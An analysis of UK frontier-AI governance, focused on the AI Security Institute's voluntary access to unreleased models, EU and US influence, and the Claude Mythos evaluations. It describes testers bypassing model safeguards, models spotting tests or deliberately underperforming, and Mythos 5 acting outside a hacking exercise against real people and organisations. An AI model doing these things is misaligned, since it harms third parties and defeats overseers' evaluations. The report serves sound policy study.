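The fullest version of their argument is the Ada Lovelace Institute's essay *Safety first?* (May 2024), which drew on interviews with dozens of people who work on AI evaluation. The first problem it describes is that access depends on the developer's consent. A developer can promise early access at a summit and then fail to provide it when a release is urgent, and AISI has no remedy.

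Consent also affects the quality of a test. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluators could usually send prompts to a model but could not examine its training data, which makes hidden capabilities harder to find. A developer might also change the model after the test, and small changes can override its safety features. The essay calls this a "bait-and-switch" risk, because the model that reaches the public may differ from the one AISI examined. Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer testing for performance or embarrassing faults over testing for wider harm to society.

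Even with a perfect test, AISI could not act on the result. The essay compares this with medicine, where drug companies have some say in how regulators design standards, but the regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. If companies set the standards alone and nobody could refuse approval, few people would trust the trials. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

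It proposed that AISI and other regulators should be able to demand access to models, training data and documents, and to block releases that looked too unsafe. Britain could impose the access rules alone, as a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, though the essay favoured aligning them with American and European rules. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that developers might pay through fees or levies. A further report that July also proposed certification schemes for independent evaluators, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research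 group* (2026). It praised AISI's technical ability but said AISI's work had no connection to regulatory action.

Several parliamentarians reached similar conclusions. In the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system if someone found a serious risk during its design. He pointed to data law's conditions on automated decision-making and said most other regulators check compliance after release. She replied that Britain had no prior approval system for AI like the one for medicines. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer urged ministers to put their AI principles into statute and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's verdict that the government's approach was "chronically insufficient".

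The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed parliamentary criticism, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November 2026. The committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, had questioned Narayan in July under its previous name. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the missing powers over access and release, the lack of an agreed definition of acceptable risk, weak controls on models that developers use internally before release, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers.

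The committee also noted that, even with more access, AISI and a developer could test the same model, agree on what it can do, and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Under the voluntary system, the developer decides. The committee wanted the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it.

Some of the pressure came from within the state. Business Quarter reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said on 5 December that independent testing of AI before commercial release should become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She contrasted AISI's £80 million a year in funding with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide.

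In 2024 the Commons science committee, chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark, saw these weaknesses but endorsed the use of existing regulators rather than the immediate creation of a new one. Clark added that the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the powers to be effective, Computer Weekly reported.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of testing is also a problem for the approval powers it proposes. It argues that developers can game existing tests, and that laboratory results reveal little about how a model will behave inside a product. A regulator deciding whether to block a model would have to rely on much the same tests, and a developer could challenge the decision on that ground. The institute answers that approval powers would improve the tests, because companies would have to produce evidence that satisfied a public authority. This may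 be right, but the first few decisions would still rely on immature science.

The critics' weakest assumption is about Britain's bargaining power. The EU has about 450 million people, more than six times as many as Britain, so a developer has more to lose by leaving it. If developers responded to a British testing requirement by launching late or not at all, Reynolds would be right about the drawbacks of legislating alone. The critics would also have to reconsider if developers regularly delayed or changed models because of AISI's findings, since that would mean a tester without powers could be effective.

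### How EU rules spread beyond the EU

Critics can also charge that, by leaving the EU, Britain gave up its vote on rules that may shape the models its own residents use. This charge relies on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes her definition, "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets". Companies that want European customers adopt the EU standard, and many then apply it to their operations everywhere, so the EU does not have to force its rules on anyone abroad.

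Lawyers call this the *de facto* Brussels effect. In the *de jure* effect, other countries copy EU law into their own statutes, which is how the EU's data protection regulation gained much of its worldwide influence. Britain has not copied the AI Act, so the Act can affect British users only through the companies.

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* sets out the five conditions of Bradford's theory. The EU's market must be large enough that companies will accept its rules to stay in it. The EU must have the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as sales to European consumers. Companies must also find it easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate products.

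Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world. Securing the model's weights on servers for European customers would achieve little if a thief could steal them from a server for British customers. The developer also needs to test only once whether the model can help with biological weapons. But it can easily vary content filters, product features and launch dates by country. EU duties on evaluation and security should therefore benefit Britain more reliably than safeguards that a company can switch on or off by region.

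Scholars made differing predictions about how far the AI Act would spread. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought both kinds of Brussels effect likely for parts of the EU's regime. They wrote before the EU had agreed its duties for models with systemic risk, so their forecast mainly concerned other AI products. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, expected only a limited Brussels effect, as did *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, warned that the Act's spread could reduce the global reach of the EU's wider policies. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* judged it too soon for an empirical answer.

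If the effect is strong, Britain lost something when it left the EU, but the loss came from Brexit, not from the lack of a British AI law. Britain could have copied the AI Act word for word and still had no vote on the next amendment. The size of the loss also depends on how much British ministers would have changed a text they had to agree with 27 other governments and the European Parliament. They might have made it stricter on frontier models or weakened it.

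### The case that it made little difference

The sceptics draw a more comforting conclusion from the same theory. If EU law already shapes the models used in Britain, the British public gets much of the protection without Parliament acting. Siegmann and Anderljung were writing about the world market and did not make this claim about Britain, but it follows from their argument. The rest of the sceptical case comes mainly from people who study national security and Britain's dependence on foreign technology.

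They start from where the companies are based. The Commons committee's *Guardrails for growth* supports legislation but accepts that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models and are beyond Britain's legal reach. Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which neither a British regulator nor the European Commission can get back once people have downloaded them. Narayan concluded in July that Britain should put more effort into making society resilient, because it could not expect to contain every dangerous model.

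The American government also controls what American companies may share. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a white paper on the episode by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who call the possibility of such a cut-off a "foreign kill switch". No British AI law could have prevented the cut-off, and EU membership would not have helped, because the order covered foreigners everywhere.

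Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, because a commercial contract cannot bind the US government. They also want Britain to run frontier models on local systems and to list loss of access in its national risk registers. They think it is nearly impossible for Britain to compete with the United States and China in building frontier models. They warn Washington that unexplained restrictions make allies look for substitutes. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States might one day have denied it GPS.

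Robert Trager and Amro Awad gave MPs similar advice in July. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports their estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest, and could disable the servers from abroad if their governments told them to. Trager and Awad proposed that Britain develop advanced AI jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the defence research institute RUSI, objected that access to frontier models is increasingly a matter of national security settled "by a narrow few".

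These writers are mostly concerned with whether British hospitals, companies and security agencies can use frontier models. Whether AISI can test a model before release is a separate question, and Washington could allow use while forbidding testing, or the reverse. Their work does support one important part of the sceptical view, that a foreign government can override any arrangement between Britain and a developer, voluntary or statutory.

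The claim that EU law protects British users is weaker. They may well get a safer model, but the developer sends its model report and serious incident notices to the AI Office, and the Act does not entitle the British government to copies. Britain also gains no power to intervene, since a recall by the Commission covers only the EU market.

The sceptics' two main arguments are also in tension. If EU law can change how American developers behave, then legislation matters, and a country that chooses to do without it needs a better defence than that the choice made no difference. But if Washington decides everything important, developers' compliance with EU law cannot be protecting British users very much. A sceptic can reasonably reconcile the two arguments by saying that only very large markets can influence developers and that Britain alone is not one of them, but this concedes that Britain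 shared that power as an EU member.

Two kinds of evidence would count against the sceptics. One would be a developer selling the same model with weaker safeguards in Britain than in the EU. The other would be AISI finding a serious flaw that American and European testers had missed, and the developer then fixing it. The institute would then have made frontier AI safer, but supporters of the divergence would still have to show that a British law would have prevented it from doing the same work.

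### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations about access to models, influence over developers, the institute's capacity, delays in release and international coordination.

| Point | If the divergence helped | If it hurt | If it made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers give AISI models earlier and more openly than they give bodies with legal powers | Developers withhold models or cut tests short when a release is urgent | AISI's access depends on decisions in Washington |
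| Influence | Developers fix the faults AISI finds without an order | Developers make costly changes only when a law requires them | American pressure and EU duties account for most changes |
| Capacity | AISI became expert because it did not have to work as a regulator | A law would have given AISI more secure funding and a clearer purpose | Britain could have built the same institute under either system |
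| Delay | New models reach Britain sooner, and defenders make use of the time | New models reach Britain sooner, with fewer checks | Models reach Britain and the EU at about the same time |
| Coordination | Other governments trust Britain as a broker | Other governments follow the AI Act, on which Britain has no vote | The United States and China decide what any agreement can achieve |

Nobody has to take the same side on all five. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective" and think it well placed to be an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. They also think it can no longer take its access to unreleased models for granted, which is close to what the critics say. *Guardrails for growth* similarly praises the institute and demands statutory powers.

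Delay is the hardest of the five to judge, because a release date alone does not show whether an earlier release was good for safety. A hospital's security team can use a new model to find weaknesses in its systems before criminals do, but criminals in Britain may get the model on the same day.

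## Whether voluntary agreements got Britain early access to models

Between 2023 and August 2026, AISI tested several of the most capable American models before their public release, although no British law required the developers to allow this. Most of these developers were slow to cooperate, and some companies that endorsed such testing in 2023 have no confirmed pre-release test with AISI.

### The promises of 2023

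In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let British officials test its latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

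The two sides had agreed on this wording before they worked out the technical details. "Priority" access did not have to mean access before release, and "access" could mean anything from a chat window to a full copy of the model. British officials asked for the weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would want them too. The officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and dropped the request. They concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

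The testers still worried that a developer could watch tests run on its own servers and adjust the model to pass them. The developers agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can give expert help with a harmless virus can also give it with a dangerous one.

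More companies joined at the Bletchley Park summit that November, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI, but no Chinese developer did. The joint text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), gave governments a role in the outside testing of frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after release. Read literally, that wording gave Britain a clear claim to test Google DeepMind's models and a much weaker one to test those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

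Sunak said that the companies at the summit had granted Britain "privileged access" to their technology, according to UKTN (2023). UKTN added that it was unclear whether the arrangement was binding. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government welcomed the companies' commitments to allow testing before deployment. Labour promised on the same day to make such tests compulsory if it won the next election.

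### The shortfall of early 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. The following month the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing recent reporting, said that three of the four major developers had not provided this access.

The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, from the same month, was more positive but compatible with this. In it, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and mentioned one frontier model that AISI had tested before deployment. He did not name the model, but it was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people told TIME that AISI tested Gemini Ultra before launch, and two of them said the test found no significant new risks. If it was Gemini Ultra, the first developer to keep its promise was Google DeepMind, which has its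 headquarters in London.

The companies may not deserve all the blame. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had only one AI researcher, and AISI was still building its tests in its first months. Developers had little reason to delay a launch for an institute that was not ready to test their models.

Britain's early access to models improved that summer. Anthropic reported that AISI had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release and had shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time.

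### The joint tests with the United States

The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It published an overview and a longer technical report for each exercise.

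NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four kinds of tests. The testers asked the model questions with known answers, gave it software tools and a task to finish, had scientists watch it work, and tried to get past its safeguards with prompts. AISI found that it could "routinely" get round the version of the safeguards it tested. AISI also measured the model's hacking skill with 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately, so Anthropic was less likely to have trained the model on the answers. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes much the same tests, without the work on safeguards.

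| AISI's tests (share of tasks solved) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, October | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The comparison models' scores cast doubt on these figures. In October, AISI compared the upgraded Sonnet with the earlier Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview. In December, it compared o1 with all four of those models. The best score among the four on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 36% in the first exercise to 46% in the second, although the two sets of challenges had the same size and make-up. NIST does not explain the rise. AISI may have become better at getting the models to perform well, or the difference may be partly chance. The ten-point rise is larger than the upgraded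 Sonnet's lead over its nearest rival in October, which was seven points.

The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their test programs to help it recover from errors, but NIST warned that a version with better tool use might score higher on many of the tests. AISI may therefore have tested a weaker model than the one customers later used.

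Both developers received the findings before release, but the public had to wait until four weeks after the upgraded Sonnet's launch and 13 days after o1's. AISI published none of its biology results for either model. NIST called the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources.

### What the memoranda promise

Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, all of which are public. By then AISI had already tested a model from each company before its release, so its access cannot have originated with the memoranda. They show how little the companies were willing to put in writing.

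Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* on 13 February 2025, the day before Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of it concerns public services, science and start-ups. On safety, the two sides agreed to continue Anthropic's research with AISI into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together on reducing those risks. The memorandum does not mention access to models.

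The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published that July, is weaker still. The parties agreed to improve their understanding of capabilities and security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, joint safety research and work on safeguards. OpenAI could decline all of these without breaching the memorandum.

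Google DeepMind agreed to more than other developers did. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, it agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information about signs of accelerating progress and emerging security risks. The word "priority" comes from Sunak's 2023 announcement and still does not guarantee access before release.

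None of the three memoranda sets a deadline for handing over a model or a minimum period for testing it. They also give AISI no right to publish its results or receive the final version of the model. All three are voluntary and not legally binding. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, while the other two have no end date. They contain no procedure for leaving and no notice period, so any of the parties could stop cooperating.

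The government also agreed that Google DeepMind's participation would neither help nor harm the company when bidding for public contracts, and the other two memoranda do not affect procurement decisions either. This removed an obvious way to reward cooperation. On paper, a developer that delayed giving AISI access would not risk losing government business.

In the same month, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute (AISI) signed a separate memorandum on research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes shared access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas" and plans for joint publications. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

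The AI Security Institute (AISI) appears to have better access than these documents require. It tells prospective staff that it has "pre-deployment access to leading AI models" and privileged access to how companies develop them. Both claims may well be true, but a company can reduce or end either kind of access without breaking a written promise.

### How deep the access goes

The shallowest useful access is the interface that paying customers use. Testers send prompts, either by hand or by the thousand with a program, and read the replies. The developer's safeguards are still in place, so the model may refuse a dangerous question that it could have answered. From a refusal, testers learn that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but little about what the model could do for someone who got round it.

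Testers often want a version of a model without safeguards. Anthropic had internal techniques for getting answers from a model that would otherwise refuse. The piece *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that AISI probably did not benefit from them in June 2024, since Anthropic would have mentioned it, but this is an inference from Anthropic's silence. NIST's overviews of the two later tests do not mention a version without safeguards either.

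Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers may hide some or all of it from customers. A tester who can read this reasoning may see that the model has recognised a test or is deliberately doing badly. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, and NIST did not specify whether the institutes could read it. AISI probably sees some of this reasoning from Google DeepMind, because Isaac and Larter list monitoring of reasoning among the two organisations' joint projects.

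A developer's internal documents, including its own test results, training methods and descriptions of the training data, can help testers decide where to look for problems. AISI reports some access to developers' methods, but it has not published which documents it receives from which developers.

The deepest form of access is a copy of a model's weights, with which AISI could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, study its internal workings for signs of deception, or run it on a secure government computer and ask it classified questions. In January 2025 AISI had neither this access to frontier models nor the infrastructure and expertise to use it. Irving told TIME that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights.

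AISI can download the weights of many Chinese models, as anyone can. It can therefore examine some Chinese models more deeply than the American ones, but usually only once the weights are public and criminals can examine them too.

The length of access also matters, because testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and repeat surprising results. Outside testers of frontier models may get no access before release, a few days, or more than 20 working days. The developer has to assign engineers to help them and may have to delay a launch.

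Limited access weakens evidence that a model is safe much more than evidence that it is dangerous. If AISI gets a model to plan a cyber-attack in two days through an ordinary interface, that shows the model can do it. If AISI fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have needed another week or a version without safeguards. Irving accepted that the science of testing was not strong enough to rule out all risks and that some of the necessary experiments could only take place inside the companies.

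### Claude Mythos Preview

The most important test of early access up to August 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave it to a limited group of organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software.

*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says AISI had "early access", but neither the firm nor AISI says when AISI received the model. "Early" could mean before the announcement or only before a general release, so AISI had the model before the public did but may not have had it before Anthropic's first partners.

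*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test by the AI Security Institute (AISI). The first was a set of hacking puzzles, in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The second was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

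Judging by these figures, AISI might have missed the model's ability if it had had less time. Suppose the model had a 30% chance of completing the attack on each attempt, and the attempts were independent. A tester who could make only three attempts would have about a 34% chance (0.7^3) of seeing no complete attack, and might conclude that the model could not take over a network. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3% (0.7^10). AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so even this test probably understated its ability.

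The simulated company had no staff defending it and lacked common security tools, and Mythos Preview was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained entry, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment.

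A newer version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's earlier finding of failure could therefore become outdated without Anthropic deceiving anyone. AISI could correct the finding because it also got access to the newer version, but none of the published memoranda guarantees such access.

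European officials had a harder time getting access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that spring that the Commission had tried for weeks to get Mythos without success, as quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, "if needed", once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

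Anthropic decided at the end of May to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). American export controls interrupted the supply of Anthropic's best models for part of June. On 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, The Next Web reported in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. There is no public confirmation that the EU's AI Office received any version of Mythos.

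From April to July, AISI and the EU's AI Office both needed Anthropic's consent to get the model, and Anthropic gave it to AISI, which it had worked with for two years. British ministers can fairly count this as a success for AISI. It is less useful as a comparison between voluntary and legal access, because the AI Office could not demand a model or fine anyone until 2 August.

### The record by developer

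AISI does not publish a full list of the models it has tested before release, so the record relies on scattered statements by AISI, the developers and the press. "Not confirmed" in the table means that no public statement confirms a pre-release test, though one may still have taken place.

| Developer | Model | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra (early 2024) | Yes, according to TIME's sources |
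| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 (late 2025) | Not confirmed; Isaac and Larter describe outside testing without giving AISI's part in it |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Yes, in a near-final version |
| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Yes, jointly with the US institute |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes, before any general release; date of access not public |
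| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | Yes, jointly with the US institute |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | Tested, but the AI Security Institute does not specify when |
| Microsoft | No model named | Not confirmed; partnership since May 2026 |
| Meta | No model named | Not confirmed |
| xAI | No model named | Not confirmed |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (2026) | Tested; timing not public |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (2026) | Tested; timing not public |

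All the confirmed cases come from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, the three companies whose leaders met Sunak in May 2023. Meta and xAI took part in the testing session at Bletchley. *LLMs on Lockdown*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026), reports that CAISI announced a testing agreement with xAI in May 2026. xAI was therefore willing to let at least one government test its models.

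The gap in early access is worst for open-weight models, where early testing would be most valuable because the developer cannot withdraw the model after release. The AI Security Institute's work on closed models partly makes up for this. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing a new closed American model therefore gives British defenders some idea of what models that anyone can download will be able to do around half a year later.

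### Did informality produce the access?

Neither AISI nor the taskforce before it ever had the power to punish developers, and supporters of the voluntary system argue that this is why developers open up to AISI. If lacking that power were enough to secure access, three of the four major developers would not have withheld their models in early 2024, and Meta and xAI would probably have confirmed tests by now. Informality may have helped, but something else must explain why access improved in the middle of 2024 and why some companies gave it and others apparently did not.

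The most obvious possible reason developers gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) access is its skill. AISI says its staff spent thousands of hours building tests and "that's why" OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic worked with it. It has an interest in explaining its success this way, but access did improve as it hired researchers and finished its first tests. By 2026 it could also compare a new model with earlier ones, using a set of hacking tests dating back to 2023 that developers could not easily get elsewhere.

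American involvement may explain part of OpenAI's cooperation. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release, and OpenAI's first confirmed pre-release test with AISI was the one AISI then ran jointly with the US institute. American involvement cannot explain Anthropic's cooperation, because Anthropic had let AISI test a model two months before signing the US agreement.

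British security clearances probably mattered too, though indirectly. AISI's staff include national security officials, who know which biological or hacking skills would be most dangerous. The testers did not put classified material into the developers' models, so their secret knowledge helped mainly in designing harmless substitutes for that material and interpreting the models' answers. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* links AISI's close partnership with the US government to Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These ties could make an American company more comfortable sharing an unreleased model with Britain than with the EU.

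Developers also benefit from the tests themselves. Anthropic has worked with the research organisation METR, and Google DeepMind with Apollo Research and other private testers, so both wanted outside testing anyway, and AISI provides it at public expense. After Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a serious hacking threat, it also gained from having a government institute confirm that the model was a real advance. This incentive to cooperate would weaken if a test threatened an important launch or produced unwelcome results.

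Developers also faced a threat of legislation, as the Labour government was still preparing its bill when AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Cooperating gave them a way to argue that the bill was unnecessary. They kept cooperating after ministers shelved it, so the threat was not their only reason, but the system that produced the 2024 access was not purely voluntary.

The evidence from the EU is mixed. OpenAI shared a specialised hacking model with the AI Office in the spring of 2026, months before the Office gained the power to fine it. The prospect of fines evidently did not deter OpenAI, and may have encouraged it to share the model. Anthropic's first confirmed EU partner was ENISA, which cannot fine it under the AI Act. That fits the supporters' theory better, but Project Glasswing was for cyber defence, so a cybersecurity agency was also the natural choice.

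AISI's skill and the developers' own interests explain Britain's record of access better than the voluntary nature of the agreements does. No tester has yet had both AISI's experience and the EU AI Office's powers, so ministers cannot show that Britain would have lost its access under a law. A developer's consent was not always enough, either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them.

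## What happened when Washington interrupted British testing

By September 2026 the US government had spent about five months gaining a say in who could use new American models, partly through formal orders and partly through unpublished requests.

### How the US government gained control over access

The White House opposed, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to extend access to Claude Mythos Preview from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit models for testing 30 days before general release. An earlier version had reportedly set 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the order called the process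 voluntary and said the government would not turn it into a "licensing regime".

Ten days later the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor. AISI and the US government had both helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch.

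As worded, the order covered AISI's British staff. Downing Street lobbied for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and that officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. Britain got no exemption. On 26 June Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls for everyone. The letter lifting them, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also removed the licence requirement for "deemed exports", which occur when a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Because of that requirement, AISI could not have avoided the order by sending British testers to California.

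The June controls are well documented. Anthropic announced them, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly confirmed their end (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government dealt less formally with OpenAI that month. According to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The article called this the first request of its kind before a launch. OpenAI's executives pointed out that the voluntary process promised in the executive order did not exist yet.

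In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the US government was now choosing who got early access to the most powerful models (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, needed approval through a government scheme called Gold Eagle. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* reports that a US official disputed this, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

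US officials met technology leaders on 4 August to settle a review process for new models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the process would apply only to closed models, whose developers control access. The White House finalised the process that month but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The British public therefore could not know whether it limited what developers could share with allied governments.

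### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in July that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms. But on 3 August Narayan told Sandle of Reuters that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies.

Four weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. The Financial Times first reported this, and Jones (2026) described it in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* as the first time the company had bypassed AISI. Anthropic's announcement said that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations", and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This suggests that Washington had a part in the decision, but Anthropic did not say that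 anyone had ordered it to exclude AISI.

Anthropic also put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale that day. According to AWS (2026), a cloud company that sells Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the same underlying model. Mythos kept its full abilities in hacking and biology, while Fable had safeguards that restricted them. AISI could presumably have paid for Fable like any other customer, but its testers would have had to get past the safeguards to measure what the model could do.

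That week, AISI did test OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and rated as having "critical" hacking ability. So if the United States already had a general rule against sharing such models with Britain, either the rule had exceptions or American officials had finished reviewing Astra.

British officials responded mildly. The Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Neither the Cabinet Office nor de Zoete threatened Anthropic with any consequence, and the voluntary agreements provided for none. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a "protectionist"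 trend among American developers.

On 4 August AISI had reported that Mythos 5, during a hacking exercise with internet access, took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The official who later defended the restrictions gave a reason other than this incident, though an American official worried about security could have used it against AISI.

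### The September request

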